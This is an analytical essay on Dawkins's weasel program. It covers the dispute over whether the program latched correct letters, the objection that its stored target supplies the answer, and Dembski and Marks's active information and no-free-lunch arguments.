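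Dawkins's printed run rules out Dembski's description, in which the program redraws every wrong character each generation. The starting string has 25 wrong characters, and nearly all of them are unchanged in the next string Dawkins printed. If the program had redrawn them all, fewer than one would have stayed the same on average. The printout does not rule out a program that locks correct characters but produces several offspring per generation and mutates the other characters at a low rate, though Dembski did not describe such a program.

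Elsberry, then a graduate student at Texas A&M University, wrote to Dembski in October 2000. He said that the steps about altering all the characters and leaving the matches looked invented, and asked what they were based on. He got no reply. He also asked Dawkins, who told him that the program did not latch, and Elsberry passed this on to Dembski. Dawkins was recalling code about fourteen years old, so his answer alone is not conclusive, but he had written the program and his answer agrees with what he had published.

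Dembski repeated the wording in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, though Branch dates the book to 2006. In October 2007 Elsberry wrote to Marks as well, after reading a draft of the article that became *Conservation of Information in Search*.

In March 2009 Dembski took the strings printed in *The Blind Watchmaker* as a sign that the program locks correct letters in place. He pointed out that if the strings are lined up and read column by column, a letter never changes once it is correct. Musgrave, who quoted the argument on The Panda's Thumb, answered that Dawkins had printed only the best string from every tenth generation or so, which would hide most losses of correct letters.

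He was right. In a program like his own with 100 offspring, only about one run in 200 contains a step-back. With that many offspring, a printout without step-backs is expected whether or not the program latches, so the columns do not help to decide between the two.

Musgrave's own illustration does not work, though. He printed the best strings from generations 130 and 140 of a run with 50 offspring, to show how sampling every ten generations would fool Dembski. But the S of "weasel" is in place at generation 130 and has become a T by generation 140, so anyone reading down the column would have noticed the change.

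Better evidence came from a 1987 programme about Dawkins's book in the BBC series *Horizon*, which showed his screen closely enough for viewers to read the strings as they changed. A commenter on Dembski's blog, Uncommon Descent, posted a link to it. Elsberry, in *Dembski, "Weasel", and Video-Level Evidence*, wrote to Dembski and Marks that the film plainly showed no latching at any position. Dembski agreed that letters of the target phrase appear, disappear and come back.

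How much the film proves depends on which strings the screen displayed. According to Musgrave, it shows every string the program generates, including the offspring that lose. If so, a correct letter may vanish from the screen because a losing offspring has replaced an earlier string, while the best string still has that letter. The film therefore shows that copying errors could change correct letters, which latching would have prevented. It does not show that the best score ever fell, since a program with elitism, which always keeps its best string, could look the same.

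Dembski replied that the program in the film might not be the program in the book. This was possible, since Dawkins had already written the program twice, first in BASIC and then in Pascal. But Dembski's only evidence that an earlier version latched was the columns. For Dembski to be right, Dawkins would have had to write a latching program, describe it in print without mentioning the latching, and then replace it within a year with one that matched the description better. Elsberry added that Dawkins, as a biologist, had no reason to build in a protection that living things lack.

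Musgrave also argued that latching would have been too much trouble for a quick BASIC program, because the program would have to keep a list of the correct positions. This argument is weak, because the program only has to skip any position where the parent matches the target phrase, which takes one extra comparison. A better reason to think Dawkins did not use latching is that his description includes no such step.

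*Conservation of Information in Search*, published in August 2009, still wrongly attributed latching to Dawkins. Dembski and Marks cited *The Blind Watchmaker* as the source of partitioned search and wrote that correct characters are "ratcheted into place". They separately analysed two procedures much closer to what Dawkins had described, but did not connect either with him. The first uses plain selection, in which a parent string of 100 zeros and ones has two offspring and the better one replaces it. The mutation rate is so low that, even when all 100 characters are right, a step back happens only about once in 40,000 generations. The second uses elitism, in which a single child replaces its parent only if it is better.

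That same month O'Leary announced her contest for the original code. The winner could choose between Stephen Meyer's intelligent design book *Signature in the Cell* and Dawkins's forthcoming *The Greatest Show on Earth*, The Panda's Thumb reported in *How to do ID* (2009). Someone using the name Oxfordensis supplied two programs, one supposedly from *The Blind Watchmaker* and the other from the television film. Dawkins did not recognise them, according to *Dembski haplessly admits to plagiarism?*, but Dembski announced he would treat them as the originals.

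Neither program has a latching rule. The one attributed to the book makes 100 offspring, redraws one randomly chosen character in each and breeds from the best. In about 1 generation in 44 it produces no exact copy of the parent, so nothing guarantees that a good string will survive. Even then, the score usually holds because one of the offspring has swapped one wrong letter for another. The program attributed to the film makes one child at a time, which competes with the parent, so the surviving strings look latched. Since nobody knows who wrote these programs, they are not evidence of what Dawkins did. They do show that by autumn 2009 Dembski was willing to accept a version without latching as authentic.

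Dembski changed his description slowly. *"War of the Weasels" article in new Skeptical Inquirer* (The Panda's Thumb, 2010) noted that by April 2010 the website of Dembski and Marks's laboratory offered an unlatched version with adjustable litter sizes and mutation rates, under the name "Proximity Reward Search". In his 2014 book *Being as Communion* he finally described the program correctly. The sample run he reproduced there even shows a correct letter being lost, when the A of WEASEL in the seventh generation turns into an I in the eighth. Branch notes that Dembski did not mention his earlier descriptions or Elsberry's letters.

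### A published model that does latch

Wilf and Ewens (2010), two mathematicians at the University of Pennsylvania, published a defence of evolution that did use latching, while Dembski was giving up the claim that Dawkins's program latched. They wrote *There's plenty of time for evolution* to answer the objection that evolution would need an impossible number of mutations. They imagined a guesser trying to find a hidden word of L letters from an alphabet of K. After each round, the guesser learns which letters are correct, keeps them and guesses again only at the rest. This is partitioned search, and Wilf and Ewens derived the same formula for the chance of finishing within a given number of rounds as Dembski and Marks had.

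Each letter waits for its own lucky draw, and the word is complete when the slowest letter arrives. The average number of rounds is therefore the average of the longest of L independent waits, which is very close to

(ln L + 0.577) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + 1/2

For the weasel phrase, this approximation gives about 104 rounds, slightly below the exact value because it leaves out terms that shrink as the word gets longer. For large K it is roughly K times the logarithm of L, compared with K^L rounds for guessing the whole word at once.

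In their biological example, the letters stand for 20,000 genes, each of which needs a better variant. They suppose that a population has a million births a year and that one new mutation in 10,000 is an improvement. A given gene then has a 1 in 40 chance of improving each year, so they set K at 40. They report a mean of about 390 rounds, compared with roughly 10³⁴'⁰⁴⁰ possible words. They dropped the smaller terms of the formula. The complete formula gives about 414 rounds, which doesn't affect their argument.

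Wilf and Ewens justified the latching in their model by saying that a population does not throw out a better gene for eye function when a better gene for liver function spreads, and called this essentially the principle of natural selection. But their model keeps correct letters by rule, so it assumes the retention that the weasel program demonstrates. Dawkins's program has no such rule, and its string keeps its correct letters only when the litter is large enough and the mutation rate low enough.

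In *Time and Information in Evolution* (2012), Ewert, Dembski and colleagues correctly identified the model as partitioned search and objected that it relies on an oracle that examines each guess letter by letter. They described Dawkins's program separately, as one that measures a phrase's distance from the target after each round, although two of them had attributed partitioned search to Dawkins three years earlier.

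Some of their objections would increase the time the model predicts, but that time would still grow only with the logarithm of the number of genes. They point out, for instance, that chance often eliminates a beneficial mutation before it can spread, and that in humans even a strongly beneficial one has at most about a 1 per cent chance of becoming established. Wilf and Ewens had mentioned this but left it out of their calculation. Including it would raise K from 40 to about 4,000 and the number of rounds from 414 to about 42,000.

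More fundamentally, Ewert and colleagues object to the model's assumption that each gene can improve on its own, whatever state the others are in. They alternate letters from "all the world is a stage" and the weasel line, and observe that the model would rate the resulting gibberish halfway between the two. They then change the rule so that only complete words count. With two-letter words, the 20,000-letter example takes about 15,000 rounds instead of about 400, and the time grows exponentially with word length.

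Whether genes are independent enough is a question for biology. A fitness landscape assigns every possible genetic sequence a height according to how well its bearer does. Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al. The time scale of evolutionary innovation*, cites the logarithmic result as true of a perfectly smooth landscape with a single peak, and says that real biological landscapes tend to be smooth enough for evolution to search them efficiently. This claim is more careful than the title *There's plenty of time for evolution*. The mathematics of Wilf and Ewens shows how fast improvements accumulate when each can help on its own, but other evidence is needed to show that they often can.

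### What depended on latching

Several people on both sides said the question hardly mattered. Branch thought little of substance depended on it, and Musgrave, again on The Panda's Thumb, called it a non-issue except for what it revealed about Dembski. When readers of Dembski's blog raised the error in August 2009, in the comments on Dembski (2009), *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, he answered that it "doesn't really matter" whether the program locks letters. Either way, he said, it contains the target sequence, checks how close each string is to it and converges quickly.

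When a commenter on Elsberry (2009), *Dembski and Marks Get One Past the Reviewers*, called the form of the algorithm a very minor point, Elsberry replied that the conceptual difference was not minor at all. He had the better case, because latching requires much more information from the scorer, which must mark every place separately so that the program can protect the correct letters. Elsberry compared this to an old login system on DEC computers that let an intruder find out which characters of a guessed password were right and keep them for the next attempt.

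Marking each of the 28 places as right or wrong can give up to 28 bits of information per guess, while a count of matches can give at most 4.86. For a random guess, the averages are about 6.4 and 1.9 bits. Dawkins's program could work without even the count.

Latching also matters for the comparison with nature. Elsberry points out that there is no evidence that living things have a general mechanism for recognising a correct state and protecting it from mutation. If cumulative selection worked only with such a mechanism, the weasel program would be a poor illustration of anything in biology. Large litters and low error rates, however, are common in nature.

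Dembski was right that the target phrase is in the program with or without latching. But in their article, he and Marks had attributed the program's success to latching, and even the one-child program succeeds without it.

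## The objection that the target phrase contains the answer

With or without latching, the weasel program compares every string it generates to the target phrase, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Many critics think this alone ruins the demonstration, because the program can only produce a phrase its author typed into it.

Creationists were making this objection by 1998, when Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland published "Weasel words", a two-page article in the magazine *Creation Ex Nihilo*. The TalkOrigins Archive cites the article and summarizes the objection as the claim that someone intelligent had to choose the target sentence in advance.

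Dembski made the objection more general in *No Free Lunch*. He used the term "specified complexity" for a pattern that is too improbable to arise by chance even once in the history of the universe and that also fits an independent description, such as "meaningful" or "keeps an organism alive". When a program seems to generate specified complexity that it wasn't given, he wrote, the complexity has always been "front-loaded, smuggled in, or hidden from view". The population geneticist Joe Felsenstein quotes and answers this passage in the National Center for Science Education's *Has Natural Selection Been Refuted?* (2007).

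Stephen Meyer heads the intelligent design programme at the Discovery Institute, the movement's main organisation. In a 2004 article for a biology journal, he criticised both Dawkins's program and a similar one by Bernd-Olaf Küppers, which turned random letters into NATURAL SELECTION in 35 generations. Meyer argued that both programs favour strings for their closeness to a future function, even when the strings have no present function. Natural selection can't do this because it has no foresight, but designers can, and he took that as a reason to infer a designer. In *Meyer's Hopeless Monster*, Gishlick, Matzke and Elsberry (2004) called the inference illegitimate because it treats eliminating evolutionary explanations as support for design.

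Jonathan Witt, an editor at the Discovery Institute, extended the objection to later programs in *The Weasel Program*, a 2021 article in the magazine *Salvo*. One of those programs was Avida, in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete.

Put together, these versions make an argument with five premises:

1. The weasel program holds a finished copy of the phrase.
2. It chooses every parent by how closely it matches that copy.
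3. The result therefore adds nothing that the programmer did not put in.
4. Other evolutionary programs do the same, though less openly.
5. Nature has no such target.

The critics conclude that such programs give no evidence that unguided selection can produce anything complex.

The first two premises are true, and Dawkins conceded both when he warned readers that life has no distant target. Witt calls this candour "refreshing" but thinks Dawkins then dismissed the problem by treating the program as a promise of better simulations. Dawkins did hope for better simulations, but he used the weasel program to compare single-step with cumulative selection, and that comparison doesn't depend on any later program.

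### Whether the program adds anything

The claim that the result adds nothing is true if it means only that the phrase is not new, since anyone can read the line from *Hamlet* in the program's code without running it. But the critics' conclusion requires the stronger claim that the procedure explains nothing because the stored phrase already accounts for the program's success.

We can test this stronger claim by keeping the phrase in the program and changing how the program selects. In *Methinks it is sort-of like two weasels*, on The Panda's Thumb, Felsenstein considers a version that breeds from a random offspring instead of the best one, which would need about 10⁴⁰ generations. A version that still breeds from the best, but gives no credit until the whole phrase is right, does no better than typing at random. Dawkins's version took 43 generations. All three programs store the same 28 characters,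 so the difference must come from how they select, which is what Dawkins wanted to show.

A critic can reply that the programmer also supplied the score, which turns the stored phrase into a series of hints. This is correct, since all 133 bits needed to single out the phrase come from the choices of parent, which depend on the score. But the program still needs a procedure that can follow the hints, and Dawkins showed that copying with random errors and breeding from the best copy is enough.

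Dembski gave another reply in 2010, when he told a reader of his blog that the program is interesting only because it produces a string that means something to us, and that nobody would care if it had converged on a random one. He may be right about its popular appeal, but the program would find 28 random characters just as quickly as a line of Shakespeare, because meaning does not affect the score.

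Dembski had also argued from the definition of specified complexity. According to Evolution News & Views' *Information, Past and Present*, he reasoned in *No Free Lunch* that the program is practically certain to produce the phrase, so the phrase is not improbable and therefore not complex. On this definition, no process that reliably produces a result can produce specified complexity. If natural selection made a biological structure likely, that structure would not be complex either, so we would have to calculate how likely it was before calling it complex. Dembski seems to have accepted this, since he sketched such a calculation for the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria swim with.

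Felsenstein measures improbability against random sequences instead. By that measure the weasel phrase is improbable, but not enough to pass Dembski's threshold of 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. A phrase of 105 characters would pass, and the one-child program would find such a phrase in about 14,300 tries. So whether a weasel program can produce specified complexity depends on which of the two definitions we use.

### Information from the surroundings

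Felsenstein also gives a biological example of selection adding information. Suppose that a population has four equally common versions of a gene, which differ only in whether one position in the DNA has an A, C, G or T. The version with the C has 10 per cent higher fitness than the others, and after 84 generations it makes up 99.9 per cent of the population. Specifying the letter in a randomly chosen copy took two bits at the start and takes almost none by the end, so the population has gained nearly two bits of information about which letter gives the highest fitness. If the same thing happened at 250 positions, the total gain would be about 500 bits, the amount that corresponds to Dembski's threshold.

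Dembski answers that selection did not create this information. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)*, published on The Panda's Thumb in 2009, describes the view he developed with Marks. If small improvements in a gene reliably bring small gains in fitness, the information was already in the situation, and selection only transferred it to the genome. Dembski had called this the displacement problem in *No Free Lunch*. On this view, finding the target is easy only because someone has already solved the harder problem of finding a fitness function that leads to it.

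The two sides largely agree about the process. Both accept that the genome gains information, and that this information reflects the conditions in which the organisms live. Felsenstein regards this as ordinary adaptation. Dembski asks how the conditions came to be so helpful, and he attributes them to a designer.

If "adds nothing" means only that the information was already somewhere in the surroundings, then it is true of every adaptation. Felsenstein points out that Dembski agrees that bacteria evolve antibiotic resistance by Darwinian means. Selection can therefore produce useful changes even if it "adds nothing" in this sense, so the premise does not support the critics' conclusion.

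### Credit for strings that do nothing

Meyer and Witt also object that the program breeds from meaningless phrases. Witt argues that natural selection tends to eliminate dysfunctional offspring, whereas Dawkins's program builds on them. Meyer illustrates the point with Küppers's target, NATURAL SELECTION. He argues that NORMAL ELECTION may look more like the target than MISTRESS DEFECTION does, but it conveys no more about natural selection.

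They are right about the strings. In Dawkins's first run, the string printed for generation 20 has 20 of its 28 characters correct, but its only complete English word is IT. By generation 30, 24 characters are correct, and IT is still the only word longer than one letter.

A defender of the program can reply that these strings do not need to make sense, because the score stands for fitness and a string with 20 matches is by definition fitter than one with 19. But this builds in the assumption that every step towards the target is an improvement, and much of the disagreement between critics and biologists is about whether evolution usually has such steps available. The assumption matters because the program becomes far slower if only complete words count.

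This objection has little to do with storing the phrase, because a program could store the phrase and give credit only for complete words, or store no answer and still give credit to useless intermediates. Dawkins defended the assumption that intermediates are useful with biological arguments, such as the value of a rudimentary eye, but the weasel program does not strengthen those arguments.

### Whether other programs do the same

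Küppers's program stores its target phrase, but the biomorph and spider-web programs do not. Felsenstein adds the example of a program by Karl Sims that breeds simulated creatures only for how well they move.

Witt's claim about later programs is broader than the original objection. He says Avida and similar simulations have at least one of three flaws: they make it too easy to avoid dysfunctional intermediates, allow far more chance events than living things have had, or smuggle in a distant goal. Only the third would mean that the program had been given the answer, though either of the others might make it a poor model of evolution.

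Dembski's version doesn't require a stored phrase either, since he counts any sufficiently helpful fitness function as smuggling. No example could refute this criticism, because every evolutionary program that works has a helpful fitness function. But the criticism is also much weaker. The TalkOrigins Archive replies that simulating fitness is part of simulating evolution, since organisms really do differ in how well they survive and reproduce. To show that a program is rigged, a critic would have to show that its fitness function is more helpful than the conditions organisms face in nature.

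### Fixed targets in nature

Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that nature has no stored phrase. Felsenstein goes further and says natural evolution has no targets. Genotypes, the genetic make-ups of organisms, differ in fitness, and the closest thing to a target is the set of genotypes with high fitness. His example is a herd of deer hunted by wolves. Mutations alter the deer's legs, muscles and reactions, and mutations that help the deer escape tend to spread, even though the wolves never compare the deer with a design.

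Dembski disagreed in 2010. He wrote that organisms may alter what counts as fit as they evolve, but that some structures are "targets that are not moveable" because life presupposes them. His example was the apparatus that makes proteins, which all living things have. He added that evolution at least looks like a search, and that the resemblance needs explaining even if nothing is actually searching.

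The protein-making apparatus is a good choice because its parts depend on each other. DNA stores the instructions for building proteins and ribosomes carry them out, so neither seems useful without the other. In *The Wonder of Evolution*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how such dependence can develop gradually. A simple gene A is slightly useful on its own and spreads. A gene B, useful only when A is present, can then spread too. Later, a modified A that needs B appears. Eventually, removing any part makes the machinery fail, although each step was an improvement when it happened.

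For proteins, Yudkowsky suggests that A was RNA, a molecule related to DNA. RNA can store information and fold into chemically active shapes, so it could have done both jobs before DNA and proteins took them over, though less well than they do. He says that we know it happened this way, which is too strong, since in the same passage he says only that RNA "almost certainly" came first. He also stresses that evolution does not explain the first replicator, the first thing that copied itself, because selection needs something that already makes copies. Dembski can fairly say that this part of life's origin remains unexplained, but a program about selection was never meant to explain it.

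Even without the evidence about RNA, Dembski's conclusion would not follow. The protein-making apparatus hardly changes now because everything else in the cell depends on it. We can infer from this what would happen if the apparatus broke today, but not that it was the only possible solution or that anything was aiming at it before it existed.

Dembski's reply is also hard to reconcile with Witt's criticism that the weasel program has a fixed target when nature has none. If Dembski is right that nature has fixed targets, the program resembles nature more closely than Witt allows. The two views are compatible only if "target" means different things. Dembski means an outcome that seems to need explaining, while Witt means a goal that the process works towards. Nature could contain many targets in Dembski's sense without containing anything like the program's stored phrase.

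### Moving targets

Dembski was replying to a reader who thought that a search for a changing target would model evolution much better. The reader also noted that if someone replaced the phrase during a run, the weasel program would converge on the new one.

Another commenter, scordova, argued that a moving target would make matters worse for Darwinists, because selection would later reject what it had earlier favoured. Evolution would therefore keep discarding its partial solutions and would never build anything complex.

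The weasel program lets us check this. Suppose that on each try there is a chance r that one character of the target phrase, picked at random, changes to a different one. The one-child program compares both parent and child with the current phrase. When k characters are wrong, it corrects one on a fraction k/728 of tries, as before. A change in the phrase turns a correct character into a wrong one on a fraction r(28 − k)/28 of tries, and very occasionally makes a wrong one right. In the long run these gains and losses balance, and the average number of wrong characters is

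k = 728r/(1 + 27r)

The program can closely follow a target phrase that changes slowly, and it loses most of its progress only when the phrase changes quickly. If one character of the phrase changes every 1,000 tries, the program's string has on average 27.3 of its 28 characters right. With one change every 100 tries, it has 22.3 right, and with one every 10 tries, 8.3. An expired password is a special case, because the whole phrase changes at once and there is no partial credit for the old one.

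How quickly natural environments change relative to how quickly populations adapt is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case. Rapid change would be a problem under any theory. As another reader told scordova, organisms made by a designer would also stop working if their environment changed too much.

The reader who had proposed a changing target later said that a realistic model would need several changing targets, linked by feedback. Predators and prey change what counts as fit for each other, and a trait can survive because it turns out to have a second use. Longer legs might help an animal outrun its predators and also wade further into a pond for food, so they would still be useful if the predators disappeared. The weasel program can't show this because each of its characters has only one use.

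### Where helpful conditions come from

In the same discussion, Ewert said that humans designed the oracle in the weasel program and asked, "Where does nature get a good oracle?" One reader answered that nature itself is the oracle, because physics, chemistry and the environment, including other organisms, determine what is fit.

Ewert replied that nature may be an oracle but is not a good one, and cited the No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, no search method does better than any other when results are averaged over every possible way of assigning fitness to sequences. Ewert concluded that we have no reason to expect an evolutionary search to do well with whatever fitness function nature provides. Another reader then told him that the oracle is differential survival, meaning that some organisms survive and reproduce better than others. This reader agreed that it is a noisy source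 of information and not guaranteed to be a good one, but added that nature has no choice of oracles.

Felsenstein accepts the theorem but denies that it applies to living things. Nearly all the possible assignments are random scrambles, in which changing a single letter of a gene would be as bad on average as replacing the entire gene. Real mutations, however, are often mild, even though they do more harm than good on average. For example, he suspects that a mutation in one of his smell receptors makes him dislike lettuce, which is inconvenient but not fatal.

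He also thinks that helpful conditions need less explaining than Dembski supposes. A gene that affects eye pigment usually has little to do with one that affects the bones of the toe, so each can improve separately. Felsenstein gives the example of his own house, where turning down the thermostat does not unlock the windows. A system in which partial success brings no benefit, such as a combination lock, needs parts that depend strongly on each other. People have to design locks carefully to achieve this, and sometimes they fail.

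This is a good answer to the No Free Lunch argument, but it doesn't show that small improvements can reach every complex structure. Meyer relies on experiments by Douglas Axe, who estimated that only about 1 in 10⁷⁷ chains of 150 amino acids will perform a given function. Their rarity alone doesn't settle whether evolution can reach them, because the weasel program finds its phrase among 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ strings. That depends on whether small steps lead to them. Meyer argues that they generally do not, citing Axe's finding that changing several positions in a protein at once usually destroys its function. But evolution does not have to change them all at once, so this evidence is less direct than it sounds.

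Dembski can still ask why the universe has physical laws that make gradual improvement possible. Felsenstein says the laws might be special, or even designed, but he wouldn't know. But anyone who argues this way has accepted that selection works in the universe we have.

### Whether a designed program can model an undesigned process

Some critics make a weaker argument, which would apply even to a program without a target. They say that because an intelligent person wrote the program, it can only show what intelligence can do. Felsenstein replies that people also write programs to simulate planetary motion, soil erosion and the weather, and that this doesn't show that someone designed those processes.

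His reply is sound, but it doesn't justify everything a programmer might add. A simulation of the planets includes gravity because real planets are subject to it. If the programmer also steered Mars towards a chosen point, the simulation would not show that gravity could take it there. In the weasel program, copying with errors and breeding from the best correspond to things that happen in nature, but the stored phrase doesn't. This is a reason to object to the phrase, but not to the fact that someone wrote the program.

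A better version of the argument is that evolution, like the weasel program, may work only because someone chose suitable settings for it. The program stalls with too few offspring or too high a mutation rate, so the programmer has to choose values that work.

However, the weasel program isn't especially delicate, since with 100 offspring it works well at mutation rates from about 1 to 5 per cent. In living things, mutation rates and numbers of offspring are also partly inherited, so selection can change them. Felsenstein cites a simulation by Lee Altenberg in which selection reduced the interactions between genes and so made gradual improvement easier. But selection can adjust such traits only in something that already copies itself accurately enough to evolve, so the question of how the first replicator arose remains.

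### Three claims within the objection

The objection combines a claim about the weasel program, a claim about evolutionary programs in general and a claim about nature.

As critics point out, the weasel program stores its answer and uses it to choose every parent. Their conclusion that the procedure explains nothing does not follow, because a program can store the same phrase and still take 10⁴⁰ generations to find it.

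The claim about programs in general does not follow from the weasel program. The biomorphs and spider webs show that breeding programs can work without a stored answer, but not how much such programs can achieve or how much of their success comes from a programmer's choice of what to score.

The weasel program shows that partial progress accumulates quickly when small improvements are available and selection keeps them, but it can't settle the claim about nature. Antibiotic resistance shows that living things sometimes meet these conditions, and even Dembski accepts that example. Biological evidence is needed to determine how often these conditions were met in the evolution of more complex structures.

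## Active information: an attempt to measure what the programmer supplies

In *Conservation of Information in Search*, the 2009 article that also credited Dawkins with latching, Dembski and Marks proposed a way to measure how much information a programmer supplies to a search. Their measure, called active information, compares the search with blind guessing. They asked researchers who write evolutionary simulations to report it along with the difficulty of the problem.

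### How the measure works

Suppose that some of the candidates in a search are acceptable solutions. Dembski and Marks call these the target. Let p be the chance that blind guessing finds the target, and q the chance that the search in use finds it. Their three definitions are

endogenous information = −log₂ p

exogenous information = −log₂ q

active information = −log₂ p − (−log₂ q) = log₂(q/p)

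Endogenous information is the difficulty of the problem without help, exogenous information is the difficulty that remains with help, and active information is the difference between them. Each bit of active information means the chance of success has doubled.

Their example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, and a person who has time for eight tries. The lock has 100,000 combinations, so eight different guesses have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. The endogenous information is therefore 13.6 bits, about the difficulty of predicting 14 coin tosses in a row. If the person learns that all five digits are even, only 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations remain. The chance rises to 8 in 3,125 and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. The knowledge supplies 5 bits, one per wheel, because it halves the number of digits to try on each wheel.

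A search that always succeeds has as much active information as the problem has endogenous information, and one that does no better than guessing has none. The value can also be negative. Trying only even digits gives 5 bits of active information if every digit in the combination is even, but if any digit is odd, the lock never opens, so q is 0 and the active information is minus infinity. *Conserved active information* (Chen and Díaz-Pachón, 2025) extends the measure to count such gains and losses over the whole set of candidates.

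Erik Tellgren criticised a draft of the article in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* (2007), two years before the article appeared. The obvious ways to judge a search are its chance of success and the ratio of that chance to the chance of success by blind guessing. Tellgren observed that Dembski and Marks had taken logarithms of these probabilities and renamed them "information". The logarithms are harmless, and Dembski and Marks compare them to decibels, which also express a ratio to a reference level.

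The name "active information" causes more trouble, because Dembski and Marks use it both for the number and for the knowledge about the target that someone has built into the search. They call these two uses equivalent, but anyone can calculate the number from two probabilities of success without knowing why the probabilities differ.

Dembski and Marks's own treatment of repeated guessing shows that active information can increase without any added knowledge of the target. If the baseline is a single blind guess, Q blind guesses have about log₂ Q bits of active information, as long as success remains unlikely. Two guesses give 1 bit and 1,024 give 10. Eight tries at the lock give 3 bits, although a person who makes eight tries starts with no more knowledge of the combination than a person who makes one. These 3 bits are absent from the lock example only because Dembski and Marks also gave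 the blind guesser eight tries.

### What the weasel program scores

The weasel phrase has 133.1 bits of endogenous information. Faster computers help little with a problem of that size, since 1,024 machines working in parallel contribute only 10 bits. For the search to succeed, almost all of the rest must be active information.

In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), Felsenstein put the active information of one version of Dawkins's program at about 124 bits, by comparing its 728 tries with roughly 10⁴⁰ for the random typist. The figure of 728 fits the one-child program with latching. Without latching, that program needs 2,859 tries, and its active information by the same calculation is 122 bits.

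Felsenstein's figure is a ratio of average waiting times, whereas the definition uses chances of success. Active information therefore depends on when we stop the program and how many guesses we allow the random typist. The table gives the results for the one-child program when it starts with every character wrong.

| Tries by the program | Blind guesses compared | Active information |
|---|---|---|
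| 27 | 27 | minus infinity |
| 2,859 | 2,859 | 121 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 120 bits |
| 10,000 | 1 | 133 bits |

The program cannot correct 28 characters in 27 tries, but the typist could produce the phrase by chance. Given enough tries, the program's score is close to the full 133 bits whichever comparison we choose, so these differences do not answer Dembski's criticism. They do show that the score is not a fixed amount stored in the code.

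Dembski and Marks also divide the information in a problem by the number of tries needed to solve it, to get an average in bits per query. They give formulas for two programs that search for a string of zeros and ones. For a 100-character string, a program that changes one character at a time and keeps only improvements gets about 0.19 bits per query. A program that makes two offspring at a very low mutation rate and keeps the better one gets 0.0022. The first program scores nearly 90 times as much as the second, even though both compare strings with the same kind of stored target.

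Ewert, Montañez, Dembski and Marks used this average in their 2010 article and ranked evolutionary search above blind search but below a method that tracks letter frequencies. They called an oracle that counts matches a Hamming oracle, after the Hamming distance, the number of places where two strings differ. They also looked for the best possible method by searching among searches, but the computation soon became too large.

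For the weasel phrase, blind guessing gets about 10⁻³⁸ bits per query, the one-child program gets 0.047, and Goodrich's method, which never needs more than 222 guesses, gets at least 0.6. All three can consult the same oracle. In the discussion on Dembski's blog, one reader concluded that active information is not strictly a measure of knowledge about the problem, because it also depends on how well a program uses that knowledge. The reader suggested using the highest score any program could achieve with the oracle, which would at least give each oracle a single value.

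Another reader remarked that a method so well suited to a Hamming oracle must do worse with other oracles. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, on which Dembski and Marks base much of their argument.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the theorem in 1997. It applies to a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, where a fitness function is any assignment of a score to every candidate. It compares search methods that never try the same candidate twice and that choose each new candidate using only the scores they have received so far. If we average over all possible fitness functions, counting each equally, any two such methods do equally well after the same number of tries. Blind guessing without repeats is one such method, so no other method beats it on this average.

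Suppose a search has scored a thousand strings. Among all the fitness functions that agree with those scores, any untried string scores 0 exactly as often as it scores 28 or any number in between, so the scores so far give no guidance about what to try next.

With 29 possible scores and 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ strings, there are 29 raised to the power 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ possible fitness functions. Nearly all of them are patternless. Only 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ count matches with a phrase, one for each phrase Dawkins could have chosen, and the one-child program needs fewer than 2,900 tries on average for every one of these. Averaging over all possible phrases therefore still leaves the program faster than blind guessing. It becomes as slow as blind guessing only if the average also includes the functions under which a string with one wrong letter is no more likely to score well than gibberish.

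Jeavons (2022), an emeritus professor of computer science at Oxford, accepts in *The Design of Evolutionary Algorithms* that people may dispute the relevance of such bizarre functions. He still finds the theorem a helpful corrective, because some early researchers in the field assumed that evolutionary algorithms would beat blind search on every kind of problem. A later result, the "almost no free lunch" theorem, supports his caution. It implies that a method that does well on some problems does badly on many others.

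Dembski and Marks infer that any search that beats blind guessing must contain information about its problem. They are right if this means only that the method suits the problem, but it doesn't follow that somebody matched the two.

### Searching for a good search

Dembski and Marks tried to close this gap by treating the choice of a search as another search. If good searches are rare, finding one may be as hard as solving the original problem. An earlier paper by Dembski, *The Conservation of Information*, compares information to money, which leaves a trail and has to come from somewhere.

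Dembski gave a popular version of the argument in *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News & Views, 2012). A child looking for a single Easter egg in a vast field will almost certainly fail, but will soon succeed if somebody calls out "warmer" and "colder". Dembski claims that the information behind these calls is as hard to find as the egg, so the guided search is no better once we include the difficulty of finding that information.

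In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) proved that searches on average do no better than blind search (the Horizontal No Free Lunch Theorem). They also proved that the difficulty of finding a good search rises exponentially with the active information we demand of it (the Vertical No Free Lunch Theorem).

Dembski, Ewert and Marks later gave a more general version, which Felsenstein and English explain step by step in *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015). This version represents a search only as a list of the chances of ending at each candidate, regardless of how the search works. For blind guessing, all the chances are equal. If we pick a list at random from all those whose chances add up to 1, favouring none, the search we pick will on average hit the target with chance p, the same as a blind guess.

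It follows that at most a fraction p/q of the searches can have a chance of q or better, since otherwise the average would be higher than p. Finding one of them blindly therefore costs at least

−log₂(p/q) = log₂(q/p)

bits, which is the active information it provides. This is the sense in which a good search costs at least as much as it saves.

If the lock in the earlier example allows only one try, a blind guess succeeds 1 time in 100,000 and a guess restricted to even digits succeeds 1 time in 3,125, which is 32 times as often. So at most 1 search in 32 does as well as this, and finding one takes at least 5 bits of information, as much as the search supplies. The actual figure is much higher. If we pick lists at random as described, only about 1 in 80 million million gives the right combination a chance that large, so finding one takes 46 bits. If we required 6 bits of active information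 instead of 5, that figure would double to 92.

For the weasel program, active information does measure something the programmer supplied. There is one match-counting program for each of the 27²⁸ possible phrases, so to pick the one that finds METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, the programmer has to pick the phrase. That takes 133.1 bits, the same as the difficulty of the original problem.

But this is because we know how the program got its target. The theorem measures how hard it is to find a search by drawing blindly from a list, and nobody has shown that fitness functions in nature arose this way.

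### Ewert's question about nature

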